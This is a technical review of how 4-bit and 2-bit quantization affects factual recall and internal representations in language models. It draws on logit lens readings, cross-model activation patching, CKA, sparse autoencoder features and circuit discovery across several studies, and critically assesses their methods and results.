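Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to study failures of factual recall, and concluded that 4-bit and 2-bit models fail in different ways. Their 4-bit models showed signal degradation, in which the model still works out the answer in the usual way but accumulated rounding error weakens it. The 2-bit models showed computation collapse, in which the components themselves stop working and the information is lost in the early layers.

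### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of their internal measurements come from Llama. The facts they tested come from ParaRel, a dataset of factual statements, and cover 39 relations with one template each, such as "The capital of [X] is".

Of the facts the original Llama answers correctly, the 4-bit copy still gets 5,661 right ("kept facts") and gets 2,116 wrong ("lost facts"). The 2-bit copy gets nearly all facts wrong, so it was tested on the same two groups.

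At 4 bits, the correct answer typically slipped a few places but stayed near the top of the model's output ranking. At 2 bits, it fell to ranks in the thousands, and the model mostly produced common tokens such as "the" and ".".

### Lens readings

For facts the 4-bit copy kept, its logit lens curve closely followed the original's. For facts it lost, the correct answer still emerged in the middle to late layers, but its probability was lower and its rank improved more slowly. In the 2-bit copy, the correct answer's probability stayed near zero at every layer and its rank stayed in the tens of thousands. Copies of Llama made with AWQ showed the same pattern, with a weaker answer at 4 and 3 bits and a flat curve at 2 bits.

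This is partly due to how the facts were chosen, since the last reading is the model's own output and the 4-bit curve for lost facts therefore has to end below the original's. The more informative result is that the answer appears in the middle layers at all.

Hidden states can be damaged even when the lens curves of the original and compressed models are nearly identical. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to a 3-bit AWQ copy of a 40-layer Mistral model, using the web passages that quantization had harmed most. The copy's readings did not clearly differ from the original's until layer 33. Yet restoring the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered perplexity only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original. Most of the harmful error had therefore built up earlier, in layers where the lens showed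 almost no difference.

### Copying full-precision states into the quantized model

Zhou and colleagues next asked whether the quantized layers could still use a good hidden state if they received one. Their method, cross-model patching, works like causal tracing without the noise, because quantization has already damaged the run:

1. Run the prompt through the full-precision model and save the hidden states.
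2. Run it through the quantized copy and record the probability of the correct answer.
3. Repeat the quantized run, overwriting the state at one token and layer with the saved state.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the new one.

Chang and colleagues trace the method to a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, who used it to compare fine-tuned models with their base models.

In the 4-bit copy, restoring the last subject token in the early layers clearly raised the probability of lost answers, with gains on a scale that runs to about 20 percentage points. The remaining 4-bit layers could therefore still produce the answer from a good representation of the subject. In the 2-bit copy, restoring subject tokens had no such effect.

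Restoring the last layer's state at the last token always recovers the original prediction in both the 4-bit and 2-bit copies, as it does in an ordinary trace, provided that the unembedding is unquantized. Bright cells at that layer and token are therefore not evidence that a 2-bit layer works.

The failed patches at the subject are weaker evidence than they seem, because each one repairs only one position. An ordinary trace of the Eiffel Tower prompt adds no noise to the words "is located in the city of". In a 2-bit model every position is damaged, so restoring "Tower" still leaves "of" damaged. The patch could fail for that reason even if some later components could still recall the fact.

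Another test by Zhou and colleagues largely answers this objection. They kept the early layers at 8 or 4 bits and switched to 2 bits at layer 15, 20, 24 or 28, so that the first 2-bit layer received good states at every position. Before the switch, the hidden states had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the original model's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The similarity collapsed as soon as the 2-bit layers began. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer that contributed nothing would leave a good state unchanged. The 2-bit layers must therefore have added outputs large enough to outweigh the good state.

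Chang and colleagues patched the outputs of sub-layers rather than whole states. They replaced these outputs throughout the upper half of each 3-bit model and measured perplexity on the passages where quantization had harmed the model's performance most. In these models, each MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The table shows the results for AWQ.

| Model | Original | 3-bit | Attention outputs restored | MLP outputs restored | MLP gates restored |
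|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.42 | 12.26 | 11.12 | 9.73 | 10.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.62 | 10.68 | 9.27 | 5.95 | 6.42 |
| Mistral 12B | 5.60 | 8.67 | 7.61 | 6.05 | 6.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.66 | 5.25 | 4.73 | 2.73 | 2.94 |

Restoring the gates alone closed most of the gap. Inaccurate inputs to the gates did more damage than the rounding of the gate weights. In a 3-bit copy of Llama 3 8B made with another method, restoring the inputs lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, while restoring the weights lowered it only to 10.45. This fits the idea of signal degradation, in which mostly intact components work from inaccurate inputs. However, the patches bring in results from half of the original model's layers at once, so some improvement is expected. The experiment also measured general text prediction, not factual recall.

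Both studies quantized only the weights. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) extends cross-model patching to a copy of Qwen3-4B with quantized activations, replacing the values of individual attention heads. It selects heads on one set of 500 items and measures the effects on another.

### Setting states to zero

Zhou and colleagues tested which hidden states the answer depends on by setting one at a time to zero and recording how much the probability of the correct answer fell. On lost facts, the original and the 4-bit copy depended on the same places, including the last subject token. The effects were smaller in the copy (its heat map scale runs to 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the original), partly because the copy gave these answers less probability to begin with.

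In the 2-bit copy, they found a diffuse pattern with no critical sites and took this as a sign that information processing had broken down. But every mark on that map's scale rounds to 0.00. The 2-bit copy gives the correct answer almost no probability, so no ablation can lower it noticeably, even if the copy still relies on the last subject token. Measuring logits instead would avoid this problem, although differences between answers may mean little in a model that outputs "the" for everything.

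### Neurons and attention

The patching results agree with direct measurements of the components. Zhou and colleagues compared both copies of Llama with the original on lost facts, measuring at the last subject token.

| Measure | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gates whose input changes sign | few | over 30% |
| Overlap of the 1% most active neurons | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
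| Similarity of the 50 main directions of the hidden states | over 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of the error's main directions with the original's | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

The second row gives the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Llama's MLPs have 14,336 neurons each, so each list has about 143. An overlap of 0.1 means that about 26 neurons are on both lists. The 2-bit copy therefore activates mostly the wrong neurons, although two random lists would share only one or two.

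Zhou and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that 2-bit errors directly interfere with the model's main features, while 4-bit errors resemble random noise. A simpler explanation for the 2-bit figure is that the copy lost the original signal. Zhou and colleagues define the error as the copy's state minus the original's. If the original state were (2, 1) and the copy had (0, 0) instead, the error would be (−2, −1), which lies exactly along the original direction. A missing signal would therefore produce high overlap whether or not anything interferes with it.

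At 4 bits, attention was only slightly more spread out over earlier tokens than in the original model. At 2 bits, it was much more spread out in all layers, and its focus at the last subject token moved to different positions.

Both methods destroy recall at 2 bits, but AWQ damages the model in a somewhat different way. In the middle layers of the 2-bit AWQ copy, nearly 80% of the gate inputs changed sign. Random signs would differ from the originals only half the time, so something must have systematically pushed the gates in the wrong direction.

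### Where the damage starts

Zhou and colleagues also quantized Llama progressively from the first layer upward, leaving later layers at full precision. The table shows how many answers remained correct when the quantized layers had 2-bit weights.

| Layers at 2 bits | Kept facts | Lost facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First 1 | 65.47% | 15.03% |
| First 2 | 41.65% | 5.29% |
| First 3 | 24.66% | 2.50% |
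| First 4 | 10.72% | 1.04% |
| First 6 | 2.51% | 0.38% |

With only the first two layers at 2 bits, Llama lost more than half of the kept facts, and 30 intact layers could not recover them. Zhou and colleagues call this damage "instantaneous and irreversible". "Irreversible" seems justified, at least for the original model's later layers. "Instantaneous" is less convincing, because each of the first four layers removed between 35% and 57% of the kept facts the model still answered, which looks like rapid accumulation.

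At 4 bits, the same test gave different results for different models. Many of the facts that Llama and Mistral lost were gone as soon as the first few layers were at 4 bits, whereas accuracy in Qwen and Gemma declined smoothly across depth. The sharp early drop does not mean that Llama stores facts in its first layers, because every later layer depends on their output.

In another test, they quantized one type of weight matrix throughout the model. The table shows accuracy on each model's lost facts.

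| Part quantized | Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Llama, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 49.30% | 38.04% | 0.00% |
| MLP input matrices (gate and up) | 63.58% | 70.65% | 4.82% |
| MLP output matrix | 64.19% | 49.57% | 4.16% |
| All attention matrices | 46.88% | 53.88% | 9.40% |
| Attention queries and keys | 71.03% | 89.70% | 48.91% |
| Attention values | 69.01% | 54.44% | 21.12% |
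| Attention output matrix | 78.87% | 88.61% | 41.45% |

Queries and keys determine where an attention head attends, while values determine what it copies. In Llama, rounding the queries and keys to 2 bits did about as much harm as rounding the MLP output matrix to 4 bits, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much recall will suffer. The table also shows that nearly half of these fragile facts survived 2-bit queries and keys, which casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' statement that no module remains functionally robust at 2 bits.

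### Could the lens be misreading the 2-bit model?

Zhou and colleagues applied the ordinary logit lens to every copy without training a corrected lens for any of them. The flat 2-bit curve could therefore mean that the answer is absent or that it is in a form the lens cannot decode. The logit lens also misses answers in uncompressed models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports scores of 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with a tuned lens for decoding geography answers at layer 27 of a Qwen model.

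The logit lens reading at the last layer is the model's output, which is wrong. It is unclear whether the correct answer exists in earlier layers and is lost later.

One possibility is that quantization has in effect rotated the hidden states. Zhou and colleagues tested for this, perhaps without intending to, with centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure compares how two models arrange the same set of prompts relative to one another. Let X hold the original's states, with one row per prompt and with the average of each column subtracted, and let Y hold the copy's states in the same way. Then

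CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all the states, or multiplying them all by the same number, makes no difference.

If two prompts have the states (2, 1) and (−2, −1), a 90-degree rotation turns them into (−1, 2) and (1, −2). Each rotated state has a cosine similarity of 0 with its original, and the logit lens would decode both incorrectly, but CKA between the original and rotated states is still 1.

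At the last subject token, the 4-bit copy had high CKA with the original at matching layers. In the 2-bit copy, CKA was close to zero almost everywhere, though the whole hidden state kept slightly more of the original structure than the attention and MLP outputs did. Rotating a representation doesn't change its CKA, so a rotation cannot explain the missing signal.

Copying an unrotated state into a rotated model can fail even if that model stores the answer, so the failed patches alone would not show that processing is broken. They count as evidence of this only because the CKA results make a rotation implausible. GPTQ also has no step that rotates the residual stream.

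The answer can survive compression even when CKA is low, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the states vary the most. Large errors can therefore hide a small, intact signal. Suppose the original's first entry is +1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, and its second entry is always 0. The copy keeps the first entry but has +10 or −10 at random in the second. CKA falls to about 0.01, although the first entry still distinguishes the cities perfectly. The logit lens would work poorly here, because normalization would shrink the first entry to a tenth of its former size, and the second might raise the score of a word like "the".

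Something like this could be happening in the 2-bit copy, whose layers seem to add large errors to the residual stream. The layer-by-layer test makes it less likely that much usable information survives, because intact later layers recovered only 2.51% of the kept facts after six 2-bit layers. But those later layers were not trained to filter out such errors, and a decoder trained to do so might recover more.

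To find out whether the 2-bit copy's hidden states still contain any trace of the fact, one could train a classifier to pick out the correct answer from those states and test it on subjects it had not seen. A tuned lens would not be suitable because it learns to match the copy's own output. Until someone does this, the evidence shows only that the 2-bit model cannot use the fact.

### Repairing the lost facts

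If 4-bit failures come from a weakened signal, strengthening the signal should restore the answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by first protecting the most sensitive weights. In Llama and Mistral they kept the first two layers at 8 bits, and in Qwen and Gemma they gave more bits to weights with many extreme values. This raised the average to between 4.1 and 4.25 bits per weight. They then found the layer with the most confident lens reading and multiplied that layer's logits by a factor α, to stop other words from overtaking the answer in the last layers.

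| Model | 4-bit copy | With protection | With protection and amplification | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 67.91% | 75.19% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 66.86% | 81.26% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 40.24% | 79.88% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 33.85% | 64.08% | 2 |

These are accuracies on lost facts, so the first column is 0% by construction. Any change to the rounding would probably recover some of them, because the model must have missed some answers only narrowly. In Zhou and colleagues' own results, a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama with no repair answered 28.17% of the same facts correctly, and a 3-bit AWQ copy answered 18.01%. A fairer estimate of protection's effect in Llama is therefore the increase from about 28% to 68%, which is still large.

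The AWQ result also means that both methods lose many of the same facts. Chang and colleagues also found this tendency on web text, where the errors of different 3-bit and 4-bit methods had an average correlation of 0.82. Some facts seem fragile regardless of method. In one test, a 3-bit Mistral model lost the most accuracy on questions about entities of middling to high popularity, not the most obscure ones.

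The amplification factor differs between models, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how they chose it or mention testing it on held-out facts. If they picked the value that worked best on the same lost facts, the accuracies in the final column are somewhat too high. Because they had only one number to choose and at least 497 facts per model, this bias is probably a few percentage points at most, far less than the gain of almost 40 points in Qwen.

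A more serious gap is that the results on lost facts don't show whether boosting an intermediate layer spoils answers that the 4-bit copy already had right. The repaired Llama copy would get at most 93% of the original's facts right, up from 73%, even if it kept all 5,661 of those answers. A proper test would report the total across both lost and retained facts.

The reason for amplifying also has a problem. Zhou and colleagues plot the share of facts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first at each layer, and describe a late drop as the answer losing out to other words. But the facts were selected because the unrepaired 4-bit copy finally gets them wrong, so its share must end at zero, and any success in the middle layers will look like a late loss. The drop is more meaningful in the protected copy, which was not used to select the facts.

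None of these repairs fixed the 2-bit models. EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices to compensate for rounding, also failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that 2-bit models need something like fine-tuning. They tested models compressed with standard GPTQ and AWQ, but not with methods designed for very low precision, such as QuIP#.

### Bit width or kind of damage?

Zhou and colleagues say that the two failures are "not strictly tied to specific bit-widths", and later work supports them. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantized configurations on 11 benchmarks. They measured how much of its above-chance performance each copy retained. For Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ, the results were:

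| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The largest model retained more at 3 bits than the two smallest did at 4. The quantization method mattered just as much. At 3 bits, Llama 3 8B retained 39.3% with plain rounding, 67.5% with GPTQ, 73.4% with AWQ and 88.5% with SpQR, which stores sensitive weights more precisely. A finding about "3-bit models" could therefore come from a model that is anywhere from nearly intact to badly damaged.

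Size did not help at 2 bits, and other work also finds a sharp drop there. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused models on 67 tasks requiring software tools. All three failed abruptly between 3 and 2 bits, with an 11-billion-parameter model falling from 71.6% to 4.5%. The quantization formats differed from those of Zhou and colleagues, so the drop does not seem peculiar to GPTQ. In most other respects, the three models behaved differently. Training can apparently reduce the drop. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* reports that quantizing a finished model layer by layer nearly always did worse than fine-tuning it with quantization on the same amount of data, especially at very low precision.

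It is less clear whether degradation and collapse differ in kind. In the follow-up, Zhou and colleagues explain damage with a single continuous quantity, the strength of the original signal relative to the quantization error. When they compared copies that differed only in bit width, the one with the higher ratio performed better in 98.3% of cases. Errors enter at each quantized matrix, and later layers can weaken or amplify them. This suggests that collapse may occur when the same kind of error that causes degradation becomes large enough to reverse gates and scatter attention. The two modes would still be useful descriptions, even without separate causes.

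On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 56.79% to 10.16% at 3 bits, even though Zhou and colleagues found that its hidden states partly kept their main directions. For factual recall, the logit lens and patching distinguish a weakened 4-bit model from a broken 2-bit one quite clearly. Chang and colleagues did not go below 3 bits because the errors at lower precision were so large that it was hard to pinpoint a cause.

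### Predicting which answers quantization will change

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested whether lens readings of the original model can predict which answers a quantized copy will get wrong, using questions with two possible answers. The lens readings all come from uncompressed models, so the paper does not show how the lens behaves on a quantized one.

Deng wrote 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a negation, which reverses the correct answer. At each layer, Deng calculated the logit difference between the two answers for one prompt and subtracted the same difference for the other prompt. In many cases, the result favored the wrong answer in the middle layers and the correct one in the late layers. Deng calls this a wrong-dip.

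Deng then compressed the models and recorded which answers changed. Answers with a large wrong-dip were three to seven times as likely to change when the compression simplified the late layers' weight matrices, as one would expect if those layers had been correcting a mistake. But dip size did not predict which answers would change under 8-bit or 3-bit rounding. For the few that changed under milder quantization, the original model's final confidence was a better predictor (a correlation of about −0.3, compared with about 0.1 for the dip).

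This fits the view that rounding error is spread over all layers and mainly changes answers where the original model's logit difference was small. The prompts test negation and similar relations rather than stored facts, so confirming this for facts would require repeating the experiment on them. In the meantime, a simple check would be to compare the original model's logit differences for kept and lost facts to see how many of the lost ones had small differences.

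Deng also measured an average dip of 0.72 in Llama 3 with the logit lens. The dip was only 0.023 when Deng instead copied the middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model finish. Comparing lens readings between models therefore requires a causal check like this on both, because the lens may exaggerate an effect more in one model than in the other.

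## Whether findings carry over between a model and its quantized copy

Suppose a trace of the original model identifies an attention head or a group of MLP neurons that helps produce the answer "Paris". A 4-bit copy may still answer "Paris" without relying on the same head or neurons. Researchers have compared models with their quantized copies at several levels of detail, from overall accuracy down to single features. The finer measures mostly show more change, but some can show a change even when the model works much as before.

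### Recall of single facts

Wang and colleagues gave three models and their quantized copies 9,696 prompts from LRE, a dataset of simple facts such as a country's capital or a person's mother. The table shows the share of prompts each one answered correctly.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.25% | 73.08% | 77.62% |
| 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 63.01% | 73.06% | 76.95% |
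| 8-bit, GPTQ | 63.22% | 73.03% | 71.39% (perhaps 4-bit) |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 60.72% | 70.33% | 72.19% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 60.10% | 25.20% | – |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 60.60% | 70.61% | 71.83% |

Most 4-bit copies lost between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of accuracy. The losses tended to be largest on relations where the original model was less accurate. Every copy of Qwen2.5-7B still named all the capitals correctly, but accuracy at naming people's mothers fell from 39% in the original to between 32% and 34% in the 4-bit copies.

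Two entries need caution. Wang and colleagues label Llama's GPTQ copy as 8-bit in their results but as 4-bit in their list of models, and its accuracy fits 4 bits better. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B lost about two thirds of its correct answers, which seems too large a drop for the "modest performance degradation" they report overall. But the same copy did better than the original on some facts in another dataset, so a fault in the copy or the test may explain the drop better than a loss of stored knowledge.

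### Which neurons and layers contribute

To find the source of the losses, Wang and colleagues then scored each MLP neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, using a method by Yu and Ananiadou that decodes the residual stream with and without the neuron's output. For four relations in which accuracy had fallen, they set a threshold at the score of the 300th-ranked neuron in the original model. Fewer neurons reached it in the quantized copies, with the largest reductions in the last layers.

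Wang and colleagues also added up the scores in each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the totals for attention and MLPs fell most in the final two layers, for all four relations. In Llama 3 8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones. The paper concludes that quantization mainly degrades information stored in the last layers, which fits the Qwen results better than the Llama ones.

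Even for Qwen, the scores show where support for the answer drops, which may not be where the damage begins. Like direct logit attribution, they measure only what a neuron adds directly to the answer's score. If rounding damages the state at "Tower" earlier on, the last layers receive a degraded input and their scores fall too. Chang and colleagues found a delay of this kind in a 3-bit Mistral model, where most of the harmful error arose before the lens readings diverged. Niu and colleagues' objection to knowledge neurons also applies, since a high score does not show that a neuron stores the fact.

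Singh and Sajjad used two measures that give quite different impressions. The first is the share of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero for every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, this share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, at most 0.05% of neurons were dead at any precision, so there was almost nothing for quantization to change.

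The second measure counts influential neurons, meaning those whose gradient-based score for some input exceeds 80% of the highest score in the layer. On yes-or-no questions, the count in Mistral-7B's first layer fell from 513 at 16 bits to 444 at 8 bits and 142 at 4 bits. The middle layer's counts at the same precisions were 936, 993 and 951.

The number of influential neurons drops from 513 to 142, but the overlap between the two versions is unknown. All 142 could be among the original 513, or none of them. The threshold also moves with the highest score. If three neurons score 1, 0.85 and 0.82, all three count as influential. If the first rises to 1.1, the threshold rises to 0.88 and only that neuron counts, even though the other two contribute as much as before.

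### Questions that take two steps

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model must recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. Wang and colleagues tested each step and the combined question separately. They report that quantization lowered accuracy on the first step by as much as 30.08% and on the second by 4.25% on average.

This contrast exaggerates the difference because it compares a maximum with an average. The maximum also does not quite match the paper's table, where first-step accuracy fell from 35.23% to 24.69% in the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, a relative loss of 29.9%, and from 7.79% to 4.94% in a 4-bit copy of Llama, a relative loss of 36.6%. First-step accuracy still fell more than second-step accuracy in several copies. In the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-7B, first-step accuracy fell from 25.03% to 22.07%, while second-step accuracy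 barely changed, from 39.07% to 38.89%.

Some copies did better than their originals. The most striking case is Llama, whose accuracy on the combined question rose from 4.45% to 20.94% with GPTQ and 19.56% with AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise can act as mild regularization, which sometimes helps a model, but that seems unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gain. The copies made with bitsandbytes scored only 3.14% and 2.90%. The GPTQ and AWQ copies both came from the same third-party publisher, so some other difference in the downloaded files, such as the tokenizer settings, could account for the gap.

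The bitsandbytes results are also puzzling. For both Qwen models, the 4-bit and 8-bit copies have the same scores on all three tests to two decimal places, which is unlikely for two different sets of weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that bitsandbytes preserves recall best, but on the single facts in LRE its 4-bit copies lost about as much as AWQ's.

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also compared lens readings directly. They measured how strongly each layer encodes the intermediate entity, "Stevie Wonder", at the last token of its description, "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their score, taken from Yang and colleagues, is the logit lens log-probability of the entity's first token. In Llama's copies, the score was lower than the original's in the shallow layers and much higher in the deep ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ and AWQ mostly lowered it. A lens curve from the original is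 therefore a poor guide to a particular copy's curve, even when the copy's accuracy is similar.

### Single features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) fed hidden states from a model and its quantized copy into the same autoencoder, then correlated each feature's activations in the two models on the same tokens.

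The main experiment used 500,000 tokens and the state after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Duan counts a feature as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5.

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Surviving | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
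| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.65% even though 18.7% of the active features degraded. The improvement is hard to interpret because the original model's perplexity in this test was 458. It was still 46 with a longer context, whereas *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* gives 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset. A missing beginning-of-text token, which Gemma models rely on, might explain the difference. If the original model was running under abnormal conditions, a small disturbance could lower its perplexity without making it a better model.

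Duan's broader point does not depend on this odd improvement. In Pythia-70M, 7-bit rounding raised perplexity by only 2.3% but degraded 13.7% of the features. A control comparing the original model with itself gave perfect correlations, so the procedure itself does not create differences.

The percentages depend on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 62.4% of Pythia's features survived with a cutoff of 0.9, compared with 80.1% at 0.8 and 44.4% at 0.95. Duan also used plain rounding with one step size per row of weights, so the 12.4% at 4 bits may underestimate how many features survive in a copy made with GPTQ or AWQ.

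A low correlation may occur because the copy no longer represents the concept in the same way, or because the autoencoder, like a tuned lens, may be inaccurate on states that have shifted away from its training data. Correlation also ignores changes in scale. If a feature is half as strong in the copy at every token, its correlation is still 1, but later layers may no longer respond to it.

Whether a feature survived was fairly predictable from the original model alone. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activations, 5% survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Pruning the smallest weights until perplexity was similar harmed nearly the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Findings about strongly activating features are therefore more likely to carry over than findings about weak ones.

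### Restoring attention heads

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* tests what a component does for the output, which correlations and counts do not show. The test uses a copy of Qwen3-4B with 4-bit activations and full-precision weights. The task was to look up a random token in a list of 16 pairs in the prompt, and quantization cut accuracy from 52.4% to 41.6%.

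The experiment ranked the model's 1,152 attention heads by attribution patching, then replaced the outputs of the top heads with those from the full-precision run. Restoring 30 heads recovered 71% of the lost log-probability (confidence interval 57% to 84%). Restoring 30 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B recovered 74% and 59%, respectively.

Restoring attention heads one at a time would have missed the damage to lookup. None of the 12 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-4B had a measurable effect when restored alone, whereas 7 of the top 12 did in a simpler copying task. The damage to lookup is apparently spread over many heads, each contributing too little to measure alone.

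The size of the recovery from these patches should also be checked, because a recovery above 100% is a sign that the patch has done more than undo the rounding error. In a copy of Qwen3-1.7B with 6-bit activations and no rotation, restoring 30 heads recovered 178% of the loss. The patch put outputs from the original model into a network that was running differently, and the mixture did better than the original.

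A second test gives better evidence that a finding about the original can hold for its quantized copy. The experimenters chose the 30 heads that attended most to the answer in the full-precision Qwen3-4B, then strengthened the same heads in the copy. This raised the copy's accuracy from 42.0% to 54.1%, and the same change raised the original's from 51.9% to 60.9%. Heads identified in the original therefore seem to have the same function in the copy, at least on this task.

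That task involves copying from the prompt, so the result may not extend to stored facts. Keeping the lookup heads at 8 bits did not clearly improve performance on TriviaQA or NQ-Open, two sets of trivia questions that the models answered from memory.

The pattern of lost facts was far from random. Under the least damaging 4-bit setting for each, four models lost 139 to 164 correct answers out of 2,000 questions and gained 44 to 58. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the answers that no other model got right. Of the answers that all the other models also got right, three models lost only 6% to 9% and the fourth lost 19%.

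The model's own confidence in the answer added little to this prediction, although Deng's results on negation suggested that the least confident answers would be lost first. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that the 3-bit Mistral model lost the most accuracy on fairly popular entities. Both can be true, because a model that gets few obscure facts right to begin with can lose a large share of them and still lose few in total. Facts that several models get right are the most likely to be available in both the original and quantized versions for comparing traces.

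### From the copy back to the original

Researchers who quantize a model to save memory need findings from the quantized copy to hold for the original. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PAHQ* for automated circuit discovery, which searches for the connections between components that a model needs for a task. The search replaces each connection's value with its value from another prompt and discards the connection if the output barely changes.

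Researchers first rounded all of GPT-2's weights and activations to an 8-bit format. The table shows how closely the search results match reference circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Full precision | Everything in 8 bits | PAHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Completing a range of years | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

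With everything in 8 bits, the search performed close to chance, partly because a patch often changes a value only slightly and coarse rounding can erase the change. This 8-bit format can represent 8 and 9 but nothing in between, so if a patch adds 0.4 to a value of 8, the result rounds back to 8 and the connection seems to have no effect.

PAHQ keeps the attention head under test in 32 bits and the other heads in 8. It cut the search time for GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21 and the memory from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes, with only a small loss of accuracy. It also leaves the rest of the network in 16 bits and converts the heads' results to 32 bits before combining them, which could account for some of its improvement over the all-8-bit search. When the other heads had only 4 bits, the score dropped to 0.61.

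Some quantized copies can still be useful for studying the original, even though the all-8-bit search failed. A copy with only its weights quantized keeps its activations in 16 bits, which usually preserves the small effects of a patch. However, the copy may compute something different from the original, and more precise patching can't fix that. A researcher could use such a copy to find candidate components, then patch the best ones and a random sample of components in the original on a few prompts, as with attribution patching.

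PAHQ works because the search tests one connection at a time. Attribution patching would need high precision in all components at once, which would eliminate most of the savings from lower precision.

### What protecting weights shows about localization

Localization can also guide the compression itself. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, keep about 0.35% of a model's weights in 16 bits and round the rest. They choose the weights with the highest value of

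score = |w| · |∂L/∂w| · |w_rounded − w|

where w is the weight and L is the model's loss on a sample of the task. The last two factors estimate how much rounding that weight would change the loss. This is attribution patching applied to weights, with the rounded model in place of a corrupted prompt.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct quantized to 2 bits, the method scored 49.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. This compares with 26.8% for GPTQ alone, 34.8% for the best competing method and 66.5% for the original model. At 3 bits, the method's lead over the best competing method shrank to just over one point.

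These results show that a small set of weights accounts for much of the damage from 2-bit rounding. They do not show that the set contains the knowledge the task requires. The neuron with weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04 illustrates the difference. If L is simply its weighted sum, each gradient equals the corresponding input, and 4-bit rounding gives these scores:

| Weight | Gradient | Rounding error | Score |
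|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.31 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.0093 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0024 |
| −0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |

The largest weight scores zero because it happens to lie on the grid, although removing it would greatly change the neuron's output. Xiao and colleagues include the factor |w| to counteract this bias, but multiplying a score of zero by |w| still gives zero.

The comparison of scoring rules suggests that a weight's general importance matters most. Leaving out the rounding error lowered the 2-bit MMLU score only from 49.2% to 47.9%, while choosing weights by size alone gave 33.0%. A weight can be generally important because every task depends on it, and the benefit of protecting such a weight is weak evidence of where any particular knowledge is stored.

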